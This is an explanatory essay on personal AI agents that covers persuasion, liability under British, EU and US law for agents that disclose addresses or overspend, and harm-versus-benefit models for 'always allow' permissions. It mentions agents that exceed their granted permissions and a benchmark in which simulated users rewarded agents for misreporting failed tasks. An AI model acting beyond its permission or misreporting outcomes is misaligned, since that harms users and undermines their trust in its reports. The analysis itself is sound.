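A change of opinion can't be valued in money, and it isn't necessarily a loss. If an assistant uses accurate facts to persuade someone that they need a pension, that person has gained from the conversation, even if a pension company paid for it. But if the assistant remembers that the user is afraid of ending up like their father and brings this up to sell them the pension, the user has lost some control over the decision, even if the pension is good value.

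One way to detect such a loss is to tell people how the assistant influenced them and ask whether they still agree with their decision, as in the book experiment. Their answers aren't conclusive, because some people will reverse a good decision out of annoyance and others will defend a bad one to avoid feeling foolish. This method also requires someone to know that the influence took place. In the book experiment, only about 22 percent of the people a model openly tried to persuade noticed any bias. Counting complaints would therefore miss most cases, because users who don't notice the influence won't complain about it.

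Harm is even harder to judge with political opinions, since there is often no agreed way to tell whether a voter is worse off for having changed their mind. OpenAI does not currently allow political advertising in ChatGPT.

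## How the law counts the harm: Britain, the European Union and the United States

Matt Robb lives in Toronto, so none of the three legal systems compared here would decide his case. Suppose the same thing happened to users in Leeds, Lyon and Montana. Each user has given an agent "always allow" permission to answer buyers. The agent accepts an offer and sends the user's home address to a buyer the user hasn't chosen. The buyer comes to the door at night, finds nobody in and leaves without taking anything. The buyer never returns, but the user sleeps badly for weeks.

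Whether these users have a claim depends on what the law accepts as damage and who is legally responsible for a message that software wrote in the user's name. The agent's maker may also argue that the product's convenience justifies an occasional mistake.

### Britain: existing law and four regulators

Britain has no statute on personal agents. Four regulators share oversight of them: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for consumer law, the Information Commission (still known as the ICO) for data protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for finance, and Ofcom for communications. They work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to personal agents.

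On 16 November they followed it with a letter to ministers about their work and what they expect of companies that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He also points out that the regulators mainly protect consumers and that, as far as he knows, no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. The letter would therefore be of little help to a user whose agent sends the wrong medical record to a benefits office.

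Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) wrote that suppliers must explain what it means to give an agent different levels of access, when people sign up and while they use it. People must be able to control the agent easily, and the terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A prompt that offers to "always allow" replies, without mentioning that a reply may contain the user's address, would be hard to defend under that standard. Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA, which did not describe the changes.

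The CMA had already published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) in March. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It concerns businesses whose agents deal with customers, such as a shop that uses software to handle refunds. Muse acts for the customer, so the guidance doesn't settle whether Meta must pay for a message that Muse sends to a third person.

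The CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be well over £10 billion. The penalties it has imposed have been much smaller. Between April and mid-October 2026, the CMA imposed just over £11.8 million in fines and ordered £2.3 million in redress across all its cases under its new powers (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*).

On data protection, Meta has promised the ICO a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The ICO will use it to examine the technology, the user experience and feedback. This could reveal a pattern that no single user would notice, such as a hundred addresses sent too early. But the scheme doesn't compensate anyone, and its value depends on what Meta chooses to report. The ICO can still use its ordinary legal powers if the reports are inadequate.

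The user in Leeds would have to bring a separate claim. British data protection law, which closely follows the EU's, lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, including distress. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to treat loss of control over data as damage in itself, at least under the older statute that applied there. *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) is closer to the keyboard case. A pension administrator had posted the annual statements of more than 400 current and former police officers to out-of-date addresses. Most couldn't show that anyone had opened the envelope. The Court of Appeal held that they could still claim for fear of misuse if the fear was well founded, and that the law set no minimum level of seriousness.

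A person who finds out that a stranger came to their house at night has a better claim than most of those officers, because there is no doubt that the address reached someone. Proving that Meta broke the law is difficult, though. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. Meta could argue that the user made that decision by telling Muse to deal with buyers. The ICO evidently considers the question open, because it asked for evidence on who counts as the controller when an agent acts (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It will use the answers to help write a statutory code.

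### The European Union: when fear is damage

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of its rules has a right to compensation. The EU's Court of Justice has spent several years deciding what counts as non-material damage.

The EU case law began with *Österreichische Post* (2023). The Austrian postal company had used statistics to guess people's political leanings, and a man was offended to find himself linked to a far-right party. The EU's Court of Justice held that, to get compensation, a claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them. But national courts may not reject the damage for being too slight.

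Later that year, in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, the court considered whether fear can count as damage. Hackers had published the Bulgarian tax agency's data on millions of people. One of those people sued the agency because she feared blackmail or worse, although nobody had yet misused her data. The court held that such fear can be damage if the national court finds it well founded in the circumstances. It also held that the agency could not escape liability merely because criminals had published the data.

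In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), the court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse gives no right to compensation. An employee at an electronics shop had mistakenly given a customer's papers, which included his address and income, to another customer. The shop got them back within half an hour, and there was no sign that the other customer had read them. In *PS* (2024), by contrast, tax advisers had sent a couple's tax return to their old address, where the new residents opened the envelope. The couple couldn't prove how much the residents had read. The court held that their fear of disclosure was enough for compensation if they proved the fear and its consequences.

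*Quirin Privatbank*, a case from September 2025, involved a message much like the one to the keyboard's buyer. A bank employee had written about a job applicant's salary demands to someone else who knew the applicant. The court held that annoyance or fear caused by losing control of the information can count as damage if the person proves they felt it.

So the user in Lyon can probably establish damage, because the buyer read and used the address, and fear after a stranger's visit at night is easy to believe. A journal, a doctor's note or messages to friends from those weeks would help to prove that fear. The award may still be disappointingly small. The Court of Justice accepts low awards for slight damage, and in a 2024 case about a leak of Facebook users' data, Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for mere loss of control over the data. Someone who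 can also prove weeks of fear should get more, but perhaps not enough to justify a lawsuit unless an organisation brings many claims together.

The breach is the harder part. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activity, so a user selling a keyboard privately is exempt, but the company that supplies the tool is not. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was a controller of personal data in an advertisement a user had posted, even though the marketplace hadn't written it. An agent's maker has more say over a message its own software composes than a marketplace has over a user's advertisement. A court is therefore less likely to accept that the user alone was in control, but no judgment has applied *Russmedia* to a personal agent.

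Under the GDPR, the agent's usefulness matters when a court decides whether there was a breach, but it is no defence to a claim for compensation once a breach is found. A company may use data without consent for a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and its security measures need only be appropriate to the risk, taking their cost into account. Sending an address to a confirmed buyer might pass both tests, but sending it to everyone who makes an offer would be much harder to justify, since the agent could easily have asked the user first. If the court finds no breach, the user gets no compensation, even if they were badly frightened.

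### The new Product Liability Directive

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent. It defines software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Software that people get in exchange for their personal data can count as commercial, so an AI agent isn't necessarily exempt just because it's free.

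The directive covers death and injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", as well as property damage and destroyed or corrupted data. It doesn't cover a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss. The user in Lyon who sleeps badly has no claim under it, but would have one if a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder and the court found that a defect in the agent had caused it.

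The directive covers deleted data more clearly than a disclosed address. If Summer Yue had lived in France and used a defective commercial agent, the permanent loss of her private email could have entitled her to compensation. If she could have restored the messages from the trash for free, there would probably have been no loss to compensate. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately, which could rule out many inboxes. It also doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so Yue may have had nobody to sue over OpenClaw itself.

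Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it keeps learning. The user must normally prove the defect, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely. These powers matter for agents because the maker holds the logs, the model and the record of what the software gave the model as input.

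The directive applies only to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and OpenAI opened Dots to users in the European Economic Area a week before that date. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the modification, and its recitals extend this to software updates and to AI systems that keep learning. Companies that make agents replace the underlying model several times a year. If a court treats a new model as a substantial modification, Dots could come under the directive within months. If it doesn't, users may have to rely on the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product under that directive.

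Britain left the EU before the EU adopted the new directive, and it still has its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which is based on the old directive. A user in Leeds whose agent destroys family photos is therefore likely to have a weaker product liability claim than one in Lyon. British consumer law offers some help. If a trader's digital content damages a consumer's other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation.

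### The United States: the unfairness test

The US has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Only the FTC can enforce the ban, so the user in Montana can complain to the agency but can't sue under this law. Since 1994 the act has set three conditions for a practice to be unfair.

**Substantial injury.** The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC explained that this usually means financial harm or unwarranted risks to health and safety, and that emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough. A small harm to many people can qualify, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Sending one address to one harmless buyer wouldn't meet the test. But if Muse sent addresses too early in one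 of every thousand accounts, more than 10,000 households would be affected, including some with residents who are hiding from someone.

The FTC made a similar argument about location data when it sued the data broker Kochava for selling records that could trace people to their homes and to places such as clinics. In 2024 a federal judge in Idaho let the case proceed, accepting that both the loss of privacy and the risk of stalking could count as substantial injury. The ruling did not decide whether Kochava had broken the law. Kochava also sold data on purpose, whereas an agent that answers a buyer is trying to help its user.

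The harm must be one that consumers **could not reasonably avoid**. Courts look at whether people had reason to expect it and a practical way to prevent it. This condition is the hardest to apply to an agent with permission to act.

**Not outweighed by benefits.** The harm must exceed the practice's benefits to consumers or competition. The argument that agents are useful fits more clearly here than anywhere else in the three legal systems. But the comparison covers only the disputed practice, not the whole product. An agent that sends a home address without asking may save its user five hours a week, but the benefit that counts is the few seconds the user saves by not having to confirm the address, because most of the five hours don't depend on skipping that step.

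A federal judge in Seattle reasoned this way in *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a case about children spending their parents' money inside apps. Amazon argued that easy purchases benefited customers. The judge replied, in effect, that the company could have kept purchases easy and still asked the account holder for consent.

### Whether "always allow" makes the harm avoidable

Meta's best argument would be that the user in Montana had a choice. They could have had Muse ask each time, left the address out of the listing, or met the buyer at a petrol station. Instead, they clicked "always allow", which is a plain enough label. On this view, the law shouldn't protect adults from a setting that does what its label suggests, especially after press coverage of what happened to Robb.

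The opposite argument is that the user may not have expected what the assistant did, because permission to reply to buyers doesn't obviously include permission to accept an offer, choose the buyer and reveal an address. Almost all the participants in the experiment by Wu and colleagues overshared despite having a safeguard, so the safeguard is weak evidence that the harm was avoidable.

The FTC has dealt with an earlier version of this problem. In a 2014 complaint, it alleged that Apple didn't tell parents that entering their password for one purchase in a children's app also let the child keep buying without a password for 15 minutes. Apple settled and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. The parents had authorised far less than the software allowed. The comparison is imperfect because Apple's customers didn't know they were allowing further purchases, while Muse's user chose a permission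 with the word "always" in it.

One sensible solution would be to treat a harm as avoidable only if the prompt made it foreseeable. If Muse had asked "May I give your home address to any buyer whose offer I accept?" and the user had said yes, the user could hardly complain when it did. If the prompt mentioned only replies, the user's approval would cover the tone of a message or a wrong answer about the keyboard's colour, but not disclosure of the address. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief on agents and conflicts of interest, notes that how often an agent pauses for approval is a design choice. A company that makes "always allow" the easiest option, and tires people with prompts if they refuse it, has some responsibility when they choose it.

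EU law reaches a similar result through different rules. Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, and the Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box isn't consent. "Always allow" requires a click, so it passes that test, but consent to replies isn't clearly specific consent to disclose an address. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a judge could divide the loss between a careless user and a careless company. The FTC's test doesn't provide for this.

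No court in Britain, the European Union or the United States appears to have ruled on what a broad permission to a personal agent covers. The outcome may vary even within one product. For example, a user who gave Muse broad permission couldn't have avoided a message it sent after confusing their account with someone else's.

### What an American user must prove

A person who sues in US federal court must show a concrete injury, and the leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), set a demanding standard. A credit agency had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. The agency had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to other businesses, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that only they could claim damages for the reports. The other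 6,332 had the same false mark in their files, but the agency had not sent it to anyone.

The majority compared each injury with harms that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as defamation and the disclosure of private information. A risk that hasn't yet led to harm may justify an order to stop the practice, but not damages. The court did not decide whether distress at knowing about the risk could be enough for damages. So a claim based on the kind of fear for which the Bulgarian tax agency may have to pay could fail in an American federal court before the court considers whether the company did wrong.

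The user in Montana is in a better position than the 6,332, because someone received the address. But the traditional claim for disclosing private facts requires publicity, and a message to one buyer isn't publicity. Neighbours, couriers and friends also already know the address. A court could instead emphasise that a stranger used it to come to the house. Federal appeals courts disagree about how closely a harm must match a traditional one, so the result may depend on where the user lives.

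If the agent's maker broke its legal duties or supplied a defective product, the three regimes would treat different outcomes roughly like this:

| What happens after the agent sends the address | Data protection law, EU and Britain | New Product Liability Directive | US federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer deletes the message unread | No damage | No damage | No injury |
| The user is afraid, with good reason | Damage | No damage | Unsettled |
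| The user pays for new locks | Damage, if the expense was reasonable | No damage, because the loss is only financial | An injury only if the danger was serious and imminent |
| A doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder | Damage | Damage | Probably an injury |
| The buyer returns and injures the user | Damage | Damage | Injury |

In the last row, the agent's maker would still argue that the buyer caused the injury. The user would have to show that the disclosure contributed enough to the injury, and the rules on this vary by country and state.

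State courts don't have to follow *TransUnion*. Montana recognises a claim for negligently causing emotional distress, but only if the distress is serious or severe, and a few weeks of bad sleep might not qualify. An individual can sue under the state's consumer protection statute only after losing money or property. Meta might also argue that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for information other people provide, protects it because the user typed in the address. But Meta's own software wrote the message, and courts haven't decided how the law applies to an agent.

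### Montana's investigation of Muse

A state can act without waiting for an individual to prove a loss. On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multistate investigation of Meta's AI agent Muse, according to MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Knudsen did not name the other states. The investigation concerns whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection law by failing to keep Muse safe and secure.

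His office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents before any lawsuit. It covers how Meta uses data from Muse's users, how minors use Muse, whether Meta's age checks work, and the profiles that Muse may create "for every person in the user's life". Most of those people aren't Muse's users, so harm to them isn't direct harm.

The reports behind the investigation include the bank balances that Muse showed to Meta's employees, which Meta attributed to hallucination. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) mentions another possible route, in which shared chat links exposed one account's details to another. The state can use the demand to ask for logs that could show what happened. Meta has 30 days to respond, which puts the deadline around Christmas.

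Montana's definition of an unfair practice is also looser than the federal one. In *Rohrer v. Knudson* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. Knudsen might therefore be able to win without proving that users couldn't avoid the harm. So far he has only asked for documents, which may show that Meta did nothing wrong or that the worst reports came from employees' test versions.

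### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones for no more than $200, and it spends $450. Older rules already determine much of what happens between the user, the seller and the bank. The liability of the agent's maker is unsettled. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, June 2026) described liability for harm that agents cause consumers as "wide open".

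The seller can usually hold the user to the purchase. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human knew of the particular deal. The federal E-Sign Act also recognises such contracts, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The state act lets people cancel some transactions after a mistake, but that provision was drafted for someone who presses the wrong key while dealing with a seller's machine, and it doesn't clearly help a person whose own software made the mistake. Britain has no equivalent statute, but a court there would probably also bind the user if the order looked genuine to the seller.

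Users in Britain and the EU have a simpler remedy for ordinary goods bought online from a business. They can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return. Concert tickets and custom-made goods are among the exceptions. The US has no general federal right to cancel online purchases, so an American user depends on the shop's own policy.

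The bank's liability depends on whether the payment was authorised. For an unauthorised payment, a customer normally loses at most £35 in Britain, €50 in the EU and $50 on an American credit card. They can lose more if they were at fault or, with an American debit card, if they report the payment late. These limits give little protection to a user who gave the agent the card.

*Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama case, shows how a court might treat the headphones. Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that Martin had authorised the use of the card, so the $50 limit didn't apply, and the spending cap was a matter between the two men. By that reasoning, a user whose agent exceeds its budget has to pay the full amount. Martin could at least have tried to recover the money from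 his associate, whereas the user of an agent can only turn to its maker, whose terms may limit what it pays. A court might also decide that software isn't a "person" to whom anyone can lend a card, a point that the American rules on debit cards leave unclear.

A purchase that an attacker causes through prompt injection should be easier to dispute, because the user never wanted it and gains nothing from it, and a thief is responsible. The bank can still argue that the user's own agent placed the order with the user's own credentials. British and EU banks must generally ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a fingerprint, before an online payment. If the bank skipped that step for a payment the user hadn't authorised, the user normally owes nothing unless they committed fraud. If the user approved the payment on their phone without reading it, the bank has a much stronger case.

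According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest, rather than only give information. Companies have to work out which of these activities require FCA authorisation. Authorised companies must meet standards for how they treat customers, so users would be better protected if an agent's maker needed authorisation than if it counted only as a technology supplier.

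The FTC's approach in its cases against Apple and Amazon is the most likely way to shift the loss from users to makers. In both cases, the FTC treated the company that set up the purchasing system as responsible for charges its customers hadn't knowingly accepted. A maker that relies on the model to stay within a budget, when ordinary software could enforce the limit, would struggle to justify making its customers pay for any overspending.

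## How to weigh harm against benefit before granting access

Courts can compensate users only after a loss, and often they will award little or nothing. Users make a more important decision earlier, when an agent asks for access and they have to judge whether the convenience is worth the risk. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed formal methods for making this judgement, but all of them require an estimate of the benefit, and good estimates are hard to find.

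### What access to personal data is worth

The best measurements of saved time come from offices. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large companies ran an experiment that randomly chose which workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025) found that workers with access spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours, a drop of 31 percent. Time in meetings did not change significantly, since one worker can't shorten a meeting alone.

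*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers over 6,000 workers at 56 companies, reports an average saving of only 12 minutes a week, compared with 3.6 hours in the other paper. The two papers seem to have measured different things. The 12 minutes was 7 percent of a total of about three hours a week, while the 3.6 hours was 31 percent of nearly 12 hours. The smaller total probably covers only reading email. Workers with Copilot answered as many conversations as their colleagues, so they didn't save the time by neglecting their email.

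Both experiments compared Copilot with no Copilot. No group had an assistant without access to their email, so the results don't show how much of the saving depended on access to personal data.

In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them. Participants noticed the personalisation but did not rate the personalised chatbots as more useful, competent or appropriate. Yet the number of personal details they revealed grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory. Five days may be too short to show the benefit of memory, which should help most when a user would otherwise have to explain something again months later.

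*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found that an assistant adapted to its users' expertise moderately reduced their effort and improved their results in a timed test with questions from a certification exam. Its detailed explanations were less helpful to non-experts who were short of time. A worker's level of expertise is much less sensitive than their private messages, so personalisation can provide some of its benefit without access to those messages.

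Task completion and user satisfaction are both unreliable measures of benefit. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models as agents that operate a computer for simulated users. These users were sometimes dissatisfied even when the agent completed the task. In one group of failed tasks, they were more satisfied when the agent misreported the outcome. A company that judges its agent by customer ratings could therefore reward it for hiding failures.

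None of these studies measured health or money. There also appears to be no trial that gave two groups the same personal agent but let it access only one group's accounts.

Surveys show what people think they would want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks, from booking travel to emotional support, and each person rated nine of them. The median amount people said they would pay to automate a task was a one-time payment of $10 or $5 a month, and about three in ten answers were zero. They wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health.

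People who trusted the agent more wanted to hand over more of the task. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers had accounted for trust and other factors. People may still care about privacy, since worrying about their data may lead them to report less trust. Some participants were happy to delegate the work but wanted to approve the final decision. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only about 9 percent of the written answers explicitly asked for this kind of control, though the question hadn't mentioned it.

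Wheeler and colleagues asked for prices in dollars, so their survey doesn't measure how much privacy people would give up for the same help. An average price would fit few people anyway. *PrivacySIM* (2026) points out that participants in Wu and colleagues' permission survey agreed on few of the requests, and that the same kind of data could be acceptable for one app and not for another.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default

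*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. 80 percent of patients therefore survive under either treatment.

Both treatments have the same survival rate, so a system that compares only survival rates can't choose between them, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. It harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10 percent.

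This is the ordinary test of whether someone is worse off than they would have been otherwise, with "otherwise" fixed as a default action, in this case no treatment. Utility is a number for how well off the person is, and harm is the shortfall, if there is one:

harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the calculation uses a causal model to average over the possibilities. Benefit is the opposite of harm, and the expected gain from departing from the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

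Someone who simply maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm if it comes with slightly more extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose choosing the action with the highest value of

expected utility − λ × expected harm

λ (lambda) stands for harm aversion. When λ is zero, the rule is ordinary maximisation. When it is one, it takes two units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the rule prefers Treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

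In another example, Alice has invested $80 and asks a personal AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. The default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that avoids risk in the usual financial sense may shrink or cancel the investment, but it never makes the $10 trade, because that trade doesn't make her return less variable. An assistant that avoids harm distinguishes losses it would cause from losses the market would have caused anyway. It never lowers her expected return, and it makes the $10 trade if it is harm-averse enough.

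The rule can also identify cases where giving up a little benefit prevents a lot of harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 percent and the effect on symptoms by only 2 percent. Restricting an agent could have a similar result if a few kinds of action account for most of the danger.

### The dispute over the default

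A rival definition, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms a person if it leaves them below that level and an alternative would have led to something better. (The full definition of a cause also covers cases in which a second event would have done the same damage a moment later.) For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but only fails to benefit him in a country where nobody expects one. For a personal agent, the corresponding question is whether users can expect it to ask before it gives out their address.

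In a second paper, *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) apply this approach to the two treatments. They take a cure as the default level and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 1 then harms the 16 percent of patients who die after it but would have survived Treatment 2. The "No treatment" figure in the last column below isn't theirs but follows from the same method.

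| | Patients who recover | Harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is a good argument against minimising harm alone, but a weaker one against the full rule, which also counts utility. No treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so if Treatment 2 were the only treatment available, the rule would leave patients untreated only if λ were above 3.

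Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. By that definition, Treatment 1 harms one patient in six, though it never makes a patient worse off than no treatment would. They also argue that the definition can miss real harm. If a thief takes someone's money and a friend replaces it, the victim is back at the default level, so the theft seems to have harmed nobody. The same would be true if an agent wasted $250 and the bank later refunded it. With Richens and colleagues' own method, one can hold the friend's reaction fixed and count only the effect of the theft. Beckers and colleagues answer that people can then tailor the result by choosing which effects to count.

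The two sides agree that no formula can determine the default. A case about a self-driving car shows how much a judgment of harm depends on the alternative used for comparison. The car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver. The manufacturer compares the injury with the worse crash. The driver thinks a warning would have let him avoid both the fence and the crash, so he compares the injury with that outcome. An agent's maker and its user could disagree in the same way after the agent makes a mistake. The maker could point to the work the agent has saved, and the user to the question it should have asked.

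### One permission, worked through

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks a month, and its user can either make it ask before each one or choose "always allow". The figures here are illustrative. Answering a request takes 2 minutes, so "always allow" saves 200 minutes a month. The harm from a mistake, including lost money and distress, is equivalent to losing 2,400 minutes, or a 40-hour working week. Assume for now that asking prevents every mistake.

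By default, the agent keeps asking for permission, so the benefit of "always allow" is only the 2 minutes it saves per task, not everything the agent does. The FTC's balancing test counts benefits the same way. If a mistake would lose the user 2,400 minutes and happens with probability *p*, the expected loss equals the time saved when 2,400 × *p* = 2, or at one mistake in 1,200 tasks.

At one mistake in 2,000 tasks, the assistant would make a mistake once every 20 months on average. The expected loss is 120 minutes a month and the saving is 200, for a gain of about 80 minutes. For a user with harm aversion λ, the permission is worth granting only if 80 − 120λ is above zero, so a user whose λ is above about 0.67 should refuse.

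That includes a user who counts harm double. This user will lose an average of 16 hours a year by refusing. People disagree about whether giving harm extra weight is reasonable. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute in medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard practice of giving a treatment whenever its average effect is positive, which gives harm no extra weight (λ = 0). Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give extra weight to the patients whom the treatment harms.

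Giving harm extra weight seems more justified when one party decides for another, as a doctor does, or a company that chooses the default setting for millions of people. A user who decides only for themselves gets both the saved minutes and the losses. They may still hate having caused the loss themselves, but if the 2,400 minutes already include that distress, applying λ counts it twice.

Suppose asking catches only half the mistakes, which is plausible for people who approve requests by reflex. The break-even point moves to one mistake in 600 tasks. At one mistake in 2,000 tasks, "always allow" adds only 60 minutes of expected loss, because the other 60 would be lost even with asking. The gain rises to 140 minutes, and only a user with a λ above about 2.3 should refuse.

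"Always allow" is no safer than before and looks better only because asking first has become worse. A company with confusing approval prompts could truthfully say that its users lose little by turning them off. The user should also consider doing the tasks by hand. If that takes 5 minutes a task and never goes wrong, an agent that asks first still saves 240 minutes a month, even after its mistakes are counted, but a user with a λ above 4 should do without it.

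A more selective permission does better than either setting. Suppose that 5 of the 100 tasks, those that involve payments or private details, account for 90 percent of the expected loss. The agent asks about these and does the rest without asking:

| Permission, at one mistake in 2,000 tasks | Minutes saved a month | Expected loss that asking would have prevented | Gain over always asking | Refuse if λ is above |
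|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always allow", if asking prevents every mistake | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.67 |
| "Always allow", if asking prevents half | 200 | 60 | 140 | 2.3 |
| Ask about the 5 riskiest tasks, if asking prevents every mistake | 190 | 12 | 178 | 14.8 |

With the selective permission, the user gives up 10 minutes a month and avoids 108 minutes of expected loss. They also have only five requests to answer, so they are more likely to read each one. This only works if someone can identify the risky tasks in advance, which is easy for payments but harder for a message in which one sentence happens to reveal an illness.

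Users can also reduce the loss by sharing less. *PromptPET* (2026) presents a program that runs on the user's device and removes, generalises or replaces the sensitive parts of a question, or hides them among invented details. In tests on real chats, its learned rules gave 3.3 times as much privacy per unit of usefulness lost as simpler rules did. This approach suits questions better than actions, because some actions need real details, such as a delivery address. The comparison of harm and benefit should also include defences against prompt injection, because some reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete.

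The choice of default can reverse the result. Suppose the agent comes with "always allow" switched on, and the user treats that as the default. Asking can then count as harm, because it takes 2 extra minutes in every task that would have gone well. If mistakes occur once in 1,000 tasks, asking would gain the user a net 40 minutes a month but cause about 200 minutes of harm by this definition, so "always allow" is the better choice for anyone with a λ above 0.2. If asking is the default, the same mistake rate makes "always allow" a bad choice for everyone, even at a λ of zero.

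Harm aversion favors whatever the user treats as normal. Beckers and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient can take a medicine that keeps them stable or have an operation that usually cures but occasionally kills. If the default is full health, the medicine does more expected harm, but if the patient is used to living with the medicine, only the operation can harm them. For personal agents, it seems best to judge harm against the more cautious setting, even if the company has switched on a different one, because otherwise the company's choice determines what counts as harm.

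### Where the calculation can mislead

An average loss of 2,400 minutes is a poor guide to disasters. Suppose that one task in 10 million leads to a loss that the user would value at 20 million minutes, or about 38 years. That adds 2 minutes of expected loss to every task, enough to cancel the benefit of "always allow". Among 10 million users, such a loss would happen about 100 times a month, but a single user would wait more than 8,000 years on average for one, so they could not learn of the risk from their own experience.

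People judge small risks of serious harm badly. Beckers and colleagues note that drivers treat the risk of a fatal accident as zero, whereas after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths. They suggest weighting probabilities to reflect how people see them. Such weights may describe people's choices well, but a user who has seen thousands of tasks go smoothly would give a disaster zero weight, even though it is the risk they most need to consider.

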